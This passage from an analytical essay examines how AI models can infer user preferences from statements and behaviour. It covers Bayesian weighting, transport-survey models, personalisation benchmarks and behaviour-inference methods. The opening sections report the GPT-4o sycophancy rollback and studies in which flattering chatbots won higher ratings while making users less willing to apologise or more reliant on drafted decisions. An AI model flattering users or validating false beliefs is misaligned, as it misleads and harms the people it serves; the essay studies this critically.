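Chat users can rate replies, but their ratings may also mislead. Anwar and colleagues assume in their model that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more deliberation. That may be true of films, which people usually rate after watching them, but a chat user who clicks a thumbs-up has often only just read the reply and has not yet acted on it.

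In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

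OpenAI trains a model like this by scoring its replies with several reward signals and adjusting it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

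Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage patterns with those of other users. The results looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April, concluded by Sunday the 27th that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version the next day.

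This episode shows that several behavioural measures can look good at once even when a model has become worse by its developer's own standards. It does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things together, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish a version of the model trained without the new signal. Ratings can still be useful, since, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

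Experiments can better isolate the effect of flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed half of the chatbots to affirm what the participant had done and the other half to disapprove of it.

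Participants who talked to the affirming chatbot rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read a single reply, and wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read a critical one.

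Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Someone who wants an impartial opinion and thinks they have received one will rate it highly, just as a worker who thinks her employer's stock is safe will buy it. Such a rating reflects a false belief about the reply, and recording it as a liking for flattery would be a mistake. The participants may simply like flattery, in which case their ratings are a good record of their taste. The study did not test how they would have rated the replies if they had known about the instructions.

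Participants were also comparing approval with condemnation. In an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would find that unhelpful even if they had no wish to be flattered. The researchers did not include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment in which just over half of the participants chose to continue with a sycophantic assistant gives some evidence that people prefer sycophancy, since the alternatives there included a neutral assistant.

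### Ratings of replies that take over a decision

In real use, people bring their own problems and may act on the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or delegate a decision that depends on their values. In one recurring pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, received it with emojis and instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next message. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

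The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these latter users had sent a message the assistant drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly".

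Timing may explain the difference. A user may be delighted with a persuasive message the AI wrote for them to send to an ex-partner, but feel differently after sending it. A user with a false belief has no such reason to reconsider while they still hold it, so their ratings stay high. If so, early ratings mostly measure how users feel about a reply before they experience its consequences.

The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Sharma and colleagues did not follow the same users from initial approval to later regret, and the two sets of ratings come from different conversations. Their classifier, an AI model, also used expressions of regret as one sign that a user had acted against their own values, and people who say they regret a conversation can be expected to rate it badly. Only some users rate anything, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply to the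 same request.

High ratings for a kind of reply do not always lead training to encourage it. AI companies often train a preference model, a separate model that predicts which replies people would favour, and use its scores to shape the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite replies of the worrying kind, and had Claude write 32 replies to each. They then measured how the share of worrying replies changed as the preference model picked the best from larger and larger groups. The share neither rose nor fell substantially. The preference model's scores did not show the bias found in the raw ratings, but they did not correct for it.

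### When a system changes the behaviour it learns from

In the cases so far, the user's wants stayed fixed while the system misread them. A system that acts on its readings can also change, in two ways, what it observes next.

A user's behaviour can change because the system offers them different things, even if their preferences stay the same. Suppose a user reads every article that an assistant suggests. In the first week, six of the ten suggestions happen to be about cooking and four about history. The system infers that the user prefers cooking, so the next week it suggests eight cooking articles and two on history, and the user again reads them all. The apparent evidence for a preference has grown, although the user has none. To avoid this error, the system needs to record what it offered as well as what the user read. Here, that record would show that the user read every article offered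 on both subjects.

The user who saved "Keep answers brief" could run into a similar problem. If the assistant takes the user's follow-up questions as a request for length and starts writing long replies, the follow-ups will probably stop, because the replies now cover what the user would have asked. The system may treat this as confirmation that the user wanted longer replies, but the follow-ups could also stop because the user is only skimming the first paragraph.

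An algorithm can also change the person whose behaviour it learns from. Milli and colleagues point out that people on social media are more likely to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so even the chronological feed in their audit was partly a product of earlier rankings. Writers may learn to produce whatever the algorithm promotes. One of the young adults interviewed by Kim and colleagues described liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many similar ones. Anyone who read a few of those would have given the algorithm the evidence of interest it had lacked when it recommended them.

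With a chat assistant, the loop could work by changing the user's opinion of themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with an affirming chatbot made people more confident that they were right and more inclined to return. If they do return, they may describe their next conflict with more certainty, which makes it easier for the assistant to agree. Their higher ratings may also enter the training data for later models and make those models more agreeable to everyone. OpenAI reported that in some cases ChatGPT's memory had made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. This might happen if, for example, an assistant stored "prefers supportive feedback" after a few pleased reactions.

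Researchers have measured individual steps in these loops more often than whole loops. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting two weeks to three months, in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side. These experiments could not capture slower effects, such as changes in what people write. In the ratings data that Sharma and colleagues studied, worrying conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users bringing up riskier subjects did not fully explain the rise. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, which would be a feedback effect. But different people may have been leaving ratings, or better models may have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

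Changed tastes are not necessarily worse. Few people would call it a mistake when someone learns to love opera because a friend kept playing it. Counting how often a user now chooses something cannot show whether they are glad to have acquired the taste.

### Whose standard makes it a mistake?

An observer who calls someone's behaviour a mistake needs a standard to judge it by, and the easiest one to use is the observer's own. Educated researchers tend to approve of long articles, balanced news and independent decisions. Perhaps when other people enjoy gossip, partisan jokes and a chatbot's advice, these researchers present their own disapproval as a finding about what those people really want.

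The objection applies to some extent to every study discussed here. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply say that a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat system 2's as the real ones, and their equations depend on that choice. In the numerical example, the extra item left the user worse off by 1 because the model gives no weight to system 1's enjoyment. If that enjoyment were worth 1.2, the extra item would leave the user better off by 0.2, and the longer session would be better.

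Kim and colleagues defined quality mainly by a company's ratings of news sources. One participant, who saw social media as a place to have fun, tried to build a feed that would keep people on the site. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the conflicts came from participants' own lives, and the researchers had no independent verdict on who was at fault, though being less willing to apologise is a harm only if an apology was due. Sharma and colleagues define harm by the user's own values, but they could not observe those values directly. They accept that high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else's judgement, and many people are happy to let a doctor or a spouse decide certain things for them.

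Taking behaviour at face value is not neutral either, because somebody decided what the feed would show, whether the next video would play automatically, and how the reply would end. Far more employees joined company savings plans when enrolment was automatic. In all these cases, an observer who reads preferences from behaviour has to say which design revealed the real ones, and the behaviour itself does not settle that. Choices alone cannot separate what a person prefers from the errors they make in pursuing it, which is a formal problem as well as a practical one.

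The objection is much weaker when people's behaviour is judged by their own standards. The Twitter users rated their own tweets, the people who wrote "it wasn't me" were judging their own messages, and someone who deletes an account after months of heavy use is overruling their own habit. A choice based on a factual error can also be challenged without disputing the person's taste. A user who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion can be told how the reply came about and asked whether they still like it.

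A person's own judgement of their past behaviour can also mislead. People often regret things that turned out badly, so a user whose message led to a rejection may disown words they would have defended if the answer had been yes. A lack of regret proves little if the person still believes something false they were told. Someone who calls an evening of scrolling a waste of time may be saying what they think a sensible adult would say.

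A reasonable rule for an assistant is to check the source of any evidence that a user's behaviour is a mistake before acting on it. If a user writes at one in the morning, "I keep staying up too late talking to you", they are staying up too late by their own standard, and the long sessions are poor evidence that they want more of the same. If the assistant knows only the time, it has no such evidence, because the user may work nights.

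## How can words and behaviour be combined into one estimate?

A system can combine a statement with an action by treating both as noisy signals of a preference that nobody can observe directly, which statisticians usually write as θ (theta). For the user who saved "Keep answers brief" and then kept asking for more, θ is the reply length that user wants. The system can list the possible values of θ and calculate how well each one explains what the user said and did.

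### One setting and ten replies

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value of θ once the evidence is in:

*P(θ | said, did) ∝ P(θ) × P(said, did | θ)*

Here *P(θ)* is the prior, the probability of θ before any evidence about this user. The last term is the probability that a person with preference θ would both say and do these things. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the system calculates the right-hand side for every θ and then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

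The last term always equals *P(said | θ) × P(did | θ, said)*. If the statement carries no further information about the behaviour once θ is known, the second factor reduces to *P(did | θ)*, which gives the usual formula:

*P(θ | said, did) ∝ P(θ) × P(said | θ) × P(did | θ)*

This simplification is called conditional independence. The table applies the formula to the brief-answers example with invented numbers. The user saves the setting, receives ten short replies, and asks for more after four of them.

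| What the user wants | Prior | Chance of saying "be brief" | Chance of asking for more after each reply | Estimate from the statement | Estimate from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Brief only on familiar topics | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Always detailed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

To account for the statement, we multiply each prior by the chance of the user saying "be brief" under that hypothesis, which gives 0.40, 0.15 and 0.02. Dividing by their total of 0.57 gives 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. To account for the behaviour, let *q* be the chance that the user asks for more. The probability of four requests and six silences in a given order is then *q⁴(1 − q)⁶*, which is 0.00005, 0.00119 and 0.00018 for the three hypotheses. We multiply 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 by these probabilities and divide by the new total to get the last column.

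The probability of "always brief" falls sharply because a user who always wanted brief replies would ask for more after only about one reply in ten. The user's statement still has some influence, since the behaviour alone would have left the probability of "always detailed" at 0.08.

The subjects of the requests affect the estimate here, but their order does not. Suppose five replies were on familiar topics and five on unfamiliar ones, and that a user who wants brevity only on familiar topics asks for more after 10% of replies on those topics and 70% of replies on the others. If all four requests concerned unfamiliar topics, the probability that the user wants brevity only on familiar topics rises above 0.99. If all four concerned familiar topics, it falls below 0.01, and "always brief" is the most likely hypothesis, at 0.86. A system that stores only the number of follow-ups cannot distinguish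 these two cases.

Conditional independence can fail in this example in two ways. First, the setting made the replies short, and short replies lead to more questions. The table accounts for this only because it gives the chances of asking for more after a short reply. Second, the ten replies may not be ten separate pieces of evidence. If the four requests came from one evening of unusual curiosity, the system should give them less weight. Treating the record as two requests in five replies would give 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03, a much weaker case for overriding the setting.

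### Where the probabilities come from

A system that watches real choices needs a general way to produce numbers like 0.1 and 0.7. The standard method assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that slips become rarer as the difference in value grows:

*P(c | θ) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′))*

Here *u(c)* is the value of option *c* to a person with preference θ, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Because of the exponential, each extra unit of value multiplies an option's odds by the same factor. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, the person picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3.

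With β set to 1, a 0.1 chance of asking for more means that asking is worth 2.2 units less than stopping. If users are half as reliable, so that β is 0.5, the three chances of asking for more become 0.25, 0.45 and 0.60. The estimate from both signals then changes to 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02, which makes "always brief" the most likely, even though the evidence is the same.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the rule to many kinds of human signal, mostly for robots. For each kind, the designer specifies which options the person was implicitly choosing from and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so whatever it was about to do was probably worse than stopping. An instruction is a choice among the things a person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey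 by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said "Stand still". Similarly, a user who wrote "Keep answers brief" could have written "One sentence only", so their wording is mild evidence that they don't want one-sentence replies.

If these signals are conditionally independent, the system can then multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may get the implicit options wrong. For example, a user who asks a follow-up question chose between asking and stopping, so a designer who treats this as a choice of a long reply over a short one would read too much into it.

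Many systems use the same β for every signal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that this is a mistake. They estimated β by giving people a known goal and measuring how well their feedback served it. In simulations, overestimating people's reliability did more damage than underestimating it, because the system became confident in conclusions drawn from people's errors. A designer who is unsure how much to trust a signal should therefore assume it is fairly noisy. However, fitting β made no difference for simulated people who consistently overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The test with real people had only seven participants, who navigated a simple grid.

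Free text is harder to fit into this scheme because nobody can list everything a person might have said, so researchers now use language models to help. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant for simulated puzzles and household tasks in which a language model scores how likely a person with each goal would be to give the instruction. The assistant identified people's goals much more accurately than systems that used only actions or took instructions literally. In an earlier experiment, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), instructions quickly narrowed down the possible goals and actions resolved the remaining ambiguity. *QuickLAP* (2025) applies the idea to physical corrections of a robot, and gives a specific remark such as "Stay away from cones" more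 influence than a vague one.

A system can base its prior for a new user on data from other users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that learns from a population which preferences tend to go together, then updates its estimate for a new person with each answer they give. This helps most when the system has almost no other information about the person.

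### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Suppose the assistant's short replies were so poor that users asked for more 40% of the time, no matter what they wanted. The same record of four requests in ten replies would then be equally likely under all three hypotheses, so it would cancel out of the formula and leave the estimate at 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The table shows what the record implies under this and other assumptions.

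| Assumption about why users ask for more | Always brief | Brief only on familiar topics | Always detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want more detail, as in the first table | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Users who want brevity often give in to curiosity, and ask 30% of the time | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| There is an even chance that the replies were poor | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| The replies were certainly poor | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

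The second row matters if θ is meant to be the endorsed preference, because a modest allowance for lapses of self-control reverses the conclusion.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *π = p(R)*. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. The following accounts therefore fit everything a person does:

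- The person wants nothing in particular and behaves this way regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants the opposite, and always picks the worst available action.

Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because each of these accounts only adds one short rule to a bare description of the behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They also show that if a realistic account fits, so does one of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans against getting it.

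In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call is consistent with two explanations. She may want to win the money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confident manner that he has the winning hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but interpreting that behaviour also requires assumptions about how she thinks.

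Economists face a related problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an analyst who wants to recover a person's rewards, beliefs and patience from their choices has more unknowns than data. If a person has two options in each of two situations, their choices reveal two probabilities, but by the paper's count the analyst would have to recover 11 quantities from them. The worker who put all her savings into her employer's stock is a simple case of this problem.

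Adding the user's words is not enough to avoid the proof's conclusion, because speaking is also behaviour. Someone who wanted long replies but always said the opposite of what they meant would also write "Keep answers brief". The worked example rules this out by assuming that people who want brief replies are more likely to ask for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and say that people must share many of them, since people routinely judge what others want and often agree. The assumption about words is very plausible for most requests, and the proof is no reason to avoid it, but the proof does mean that a designer has to choose such assumptions, because no amount of user data will supply them.

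Once a designer has made some assumptions, further evidence can greatly improve the estimate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning from people's behaviour on tasks where researchers already know what those people want, which reveals how they tend to err. An assistant could also change the suspected cause of the user's behaviour. In the third row of the table, the replies had an even chance of being poor. Suppose the assistant then writes ten short replies that are known to be good, and the user asks for more after only one. The probability of "always brief" rises from 0.56 to 0.93. Ten more replies of unknown quality would have been much less informative. The assistant could also ask the user, though that has its own drawbacks.

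### One model from surveys and real choices

Transport planners have combined words and behaviour for decades. They know which trains people take today, but not how many would take a new kind of train, so they also survey people about hypothetical journeys. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed a way to estimate one model from both sources in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Using data on commuters, they found that stated intentions helped to predict behaviour once the model corrected for their biases and errors. Bhat and Castelar note that marketing researchers also combine the two sources.

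Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, set out the method in full. The model gives each option a value in real life and another in the survey:

*real value = β·x + α·w + noise*

*survey value = β·x + γ·z + noise*

In these equations, β is a set of weights on features such as time and cost, not the reliability parameter above. Both equations use the same weights, so the researchers assume that people trade time against money in the same way in a survey as at the station. The terms in *w* apply only to real choices, and those in *z* apply only to the survey, where they absorb its biases and the effect of services that do not exist yet. Another parameter, μ, sets the relative noise. The chance of a real choice depends on *exp(V)*, where *V* is an option's value without the noise, and the chance of a survey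 answer depends on *exp(μV)*. If μ is below 1, survey answers are noisier than real choices. The researchers then find the parameter values that make the two sets of data together most probable.

They applied this to a Japanese rail corridor where four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages and were always full. The choice data alone could not show the effect of adding more of these trains. The combined model predicted that raising the number to 13 would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, an increase of 5%. An assistant is in a similar position if a user says they like diagrams but no reply has ever included one, because the user's statement is its only evidence about that option.

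The assumption of shared weights may not hold here. Business travellers valued an hour of their time at about 1,500 yen according to their real choices, 400 yen according to the survey, and 560 yen in the combined model. However, the true values may not differ, because the samples were small and none of the three estimates of the effect of travel time was statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey answers also came only from bus and car passengers. The estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so there was no clear sign that the answers were noisier than the choices.

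A recent application found much noisier survey answers. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, combined 14,502 trips recorded by a phone app with 622 survey responses from the same project, and estimated μ at 0.298. At that value, an option that would be chosen 88% of the time on real trips would be chosen only 64% of the time in the survey. When the researchers kept only the trips that had prompted a survey question, μ rose to 0.491, which raises the 64% to 73%. They attribute much of the apparent noise to the imbalance between the two datasets. A system that estimates how far to trust a user's words could likewise trust them too little if it has thousands of clicks but only a few statements.

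Assistants have an advantage over many surveys because their records of words and actions come from the same person. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) shows that with such matched data, survey answers can help isolate what causes real choices, even if the answers are biased. When the two sources cover different people, the same method generally yields only a range of possible values.

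### Why fixed weights fail

A designer could avoid all this modelling by adopting a fixed rule, such as 30% words and 70% behaviour. Social media platforms already use fixed weights to combine different behaviours. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites a leaked TikTok document with a formula for ranking videos, which multiplies the predicted chances of a like, a comment and a play, and the predicted viewing time, by fixed weights and adds the results. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its internal research found that the weight on the angry reaction increased misinformation and toxic content.

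Fixed weights work only if the reliability of each signal stays the same. Suppose an assistant makes two estimates of how many words a user wants in a reply, one from the user's statements and one from their behaviour. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and average zero, the best weight on each estimate is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. In the table, the user's statements are the better guide for recipes, and their behaviour is better for tax questions. The numbers are again invented.

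| Topic | Error using words only | Error using behaviour only | Error with 30% words, 70% behaviour | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 50 | 100 | 72 | 45 (80% words) |
| Tax questions | 100 | 50 | 46 | 45 (20% words) |

The 30/70 rule is almost perfect for tax questions, but for recipes it is much worse than ignoring behaviour. An equal split would give an error of 56 on each topic, so the assistant would do better to use only the signal that is more reliable for that topic.

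Milli, Pierson and Garg derive a similar rule for feeds. The best weight on a behaviour is proportional to how closely it tracks what users value and inversely proportional to the variance of the platform's predictions of it. A like can therefore deserve less weight than a click even if it tracks value more closely. For example, if a like tracks value three times as closely but its predictions have six times the variance, it should get half the click's weight.

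A fixed weight also fails to reflect how much evidence there is. In Bayes' rule, every new reply adds another factor, so the influence of behaviour grows as the record does. The 30/70 rule gives behaviour 70% of the weight whether there has been one reply or a thousand, and even when the replies contain no information. In the case where all the replies were poor, behaviour alone leaves "always brief" at its prior of 0.5. The rule would mix this with the 0.70 from the statement to get 0.56, so uninformative evidence would greatly weaken the user's clear request.

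*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes an experiment which suggests that the best weight to give words varies in practice. About 900 people each made 20 choices, half between responses to moral dilemmas and half between films. After each choice, some participants saw three of the system's guesses about their preferences in plain language, such as a liking for emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each guess, and another could adjust it on a five-level scale. The system then shifted its choice-based estimate towards these edits.

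For the dilemmas, confirming or removing the system's guesses improved predictions of other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and adjusting the guesses improved them by 2.3 points. For films, adjusting guesses improved predictions by 2.6 points, but confirming or removing them made no detectable difference. The edits helped most when the system had seen few choices, and less as it saw more. The best weight to give the edits differed between dilemmas and films, and the weight used for the dilemmas during the experiment turned out to be too high. Participants preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in every case, including the one with no detectable gain in accuracy, so a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts better.

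Averaging can also produce an answer that the user never wants. A user who wants 50 words on familiar topics and 400 on unfamiliar ones would get a medium-length reply to everything. Averaging makes no sense for a peanut allergy, because a recipe with fewer peanuts is still unsuitable.

Engineers can understand and adjust simple weights, while a system that tries to learn how reliable each signal is for every user and topic will often have too little data to do it well. A reasonable compromise might be to estimate reliability from many users for a few broad kinds of preference, such as health needs, tone and length, and adjust it for an individual only as evidence builds up.

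## What do current assistants infer about their users, and how often are they right?

The calculation for the user who saved "Keep answers brief" started from a given list of three possible preferences. In ordinary use, an assistant has to come up with the possibilities from conversations that are mostly about something else. Researchers test this ability by giving a model a record of someone's conversations or activities and asking what that person would prefer.

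### Preferences that nobody stated

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. Most of these preferences come up only in passing, while the user is asking for help with something else. For example, a user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions what they eat. Later the user asks a question, and the model being tested picks from four reasonable replies, only one of which suits that user. Random guessing would score 25%. In December 2025, variants of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 40% and 55% on these questions and on a version with free-text answers.

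Removing irrelevant conversations, which cut each record to a quarter of its length, did not significantly change accuracy, so the models seem to have more trouble interpreting clues than finding them. Working out whose preference a clue reveals was especially hard. Average accuracy across the models tested was 42.1% for users' own preferences, but only 17.5% (with a wide margin of error) when the model had to tell someone else's preferences from the user's. Real users often paste in text that other people wrote, so an assistant that translates a friend's message about a shellfish allergy could easily attribute the allergy to the user.

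GPT-5 wrote and checked all of this material, so the simulated users drop hints the way a language model predicts people would. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses data from 42 real people, who logged meals, work, shopping and other activities for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. In its test, JARVIS-Bench, 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, predicted the answers from the logs.

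With no information about the participant, the models averaged 34.8%, presumably because some answers are more common than others. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and adding a profile of the participant raised it by another 3.5 points. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. When the models also received deliberately vague hints drawn from the participant's own survey answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.2%, the highest in the study. No deployed assistant would have such hints, so 55% is the better estimate of what a current model can infer from a month-long log.

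Even 55% is probably too high, because about half of the log entries are synthetic. A language model wrote them to fill gaps in the real logs and included clues to the participant's survey answers. Removing these entries lowered accuracy from the log by 2 to 11 points for four representative models.

The benchmark also treats the survey answers as correct, although they are stated preferences. If a participant says they prefer to cook at home but their log is full of restaurants, a model that predicts "eats out" gets no credit. Some of the errors may therefore be correct inferences about revealed preferences that differ from the stated ones, and the score does not separate these from bad inferences. People also tend to change some of their answers when they take a survey twice, so it may be impossible for any system to score 100%.

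Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ten models could predict when a participant would want help. Participants had wanted help at 111 of 254 moments. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's predictions that were correct with the share of those 111 moments it identified. The best model working from text scored 70.5%. An assistant that offered help every time would score 60.8%, and four of the ten models did no better. The test did not include any of the newest GPT or Claude models.

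An assistant can also ask about a preference instead of inferring it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had four small models, all now out of date, question simulated users who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. The models' success in finding the hidden information ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and how much there was to find. The order of the questions affected how many a model needed. For example, when a user wanted restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o mini began with general questions and found on its third that the user avoided spicy food. Another model asked about regional dishes and festivals first and needed five questions.

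### Telling a person from a stereotype

A model can do fairly well on tests like these by predicting what people of a certain type usually want. Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated users some preferences that fit the stereotype for their background, some that contradicted it and some that were neutral. Average accuracy was 48.9% for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that contradicted the stereotype. The models were least accurate for people with unusual tastes, who arguably have the most to gain from personalisation.

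Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, devised a test in which stereotypes are useless. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in how they write, such as enthusiasm. At the start of each run, the researchers randomly decide which quality of reply users with each trait prefer, so enthusiastic writers may want persuasive replies in one run and unpersuasive ones in the next. The system is not shown these pairings, only what users write and, during training, how they score different replies.

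In symbols, a user's traits form a list *a*, with 1 for a trait the user has, −1 for its opposite and 0 for a trait that plays no part. The hidden mapping is a table of random numbers *C*, and the user's preferences are *p = C·a*. A judge, which is another language model, gives each reply a score *J* for every quality, and the reply earns:

*reward = Σ p·J*

Suppose the judge gives a reply 8 for persuasiveness. This adds 8 to the reward if the user wants persuasive replies and subtracts 8 if the user wants the opposite. The two cases are equally likely, so a system that ignores the user earns zero on average, whatever it writes and however biased the judge is. This protection is useful because judges' ratings are easy to inflate. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, the judge's rating for personalisation more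 than doubled.

The most successful method trained a classifier to predict from a user's prompts which quality that user cared about most, then instructed the model to write accordingly. With the stronger of the two models tested, these replies beat generic ones for 64% of users, excluding ties, when the classifier was given two of the user's prompts, and for 69% when it was given four. When the researchers supplied the true preference, the figure was 74%, so even with perfect inference, roughly a quarter of users would have been better off with the generic reply.

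APM removes the stereotypes a model brings from its earlier training, but the classifier still generalises about groups. It learns from 4,000 other users that people who write in a certain way want a certain kind of reply. In the simulation this is always true, because users with the same traits have the same preferences. A good score therefore shows that a system can learn such associations from evidence, but not that it can recognise an enthusiastic writer who doesn't want what other enthusiastic writers want.

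### From actions to motives

All of these tests ask what a person prefers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, try to infer why people act as they do. Their method takes chat logs or screenshots of a person's computer and works upwards in layers:

1. A language model writes factual observations about each session, which is one chat thread or one day of computer use.
2. A second model groups observations from that session that form a pattern, contradict each other or are in tension. One observation can belong to several groups or to none.
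3. For each group, the model proposes a motive that would explain the observations, and lists the ones that support it. Zhao and colleagues call the result an insight.
4. The model then treats the insights from all the sessions as its new raw material and repeats the process. The final insights come with the situations they apply to and links down to the original observations.

In one example, a researcher called Amy asks ChatGPT to make her draft more theoretically grounded, then rejects the new version as "too pretentious". She also keeps adjusting its output to match her own tone. From this, the system infers that she wants AI to speed up her writing but this conflicts with her strong personal voice. After combining this with other sessions, it concludes that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. It limits this claim to when she presents academic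 work.

The model's search for tension can reveal differences between a person's plans and actions. One insight was that a participant hoped to engage deeply with academic material but relied on AI when short of time. A system that only counted requests would have recorded that the participant liked AI summaries.

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. On a scale from −3 to 3, they then rated statements about themselves generated by this method and by an earlier one that mainly reports what users do. The new method scored much higher for revealing something important about who the person was (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the added depth did not reduce accuracy, but with only nine people, the test could easily have missed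 a real loss.

A participant's agreement is also weaker evidence for a motive than for a fact. People can easily confirm that they use a particular timer app, but Nisbett and Wilson's studies suggest that they judge explanations of their own behaviour largely by how plausible they sound, and language models are good at producing plausible explanations. One participant in a later part of the study said a therapist would need several meetings to reach the same conclusion. That participant found the insight convincing, but might have found one written about somebody else convincing too, and the ratings did not include any insights written about other people.

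Participants did reject some insights. One insight presented a man's evenings of cooking with friends as in conflict with his research and implied that the cooking was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but saw nothing wrong with that. A model instructed to look for tension will tend to find it, and its output may also favor one side. Another participant said the system had observed her only during spring break, so its conclusions were true of that week but not of her in general.

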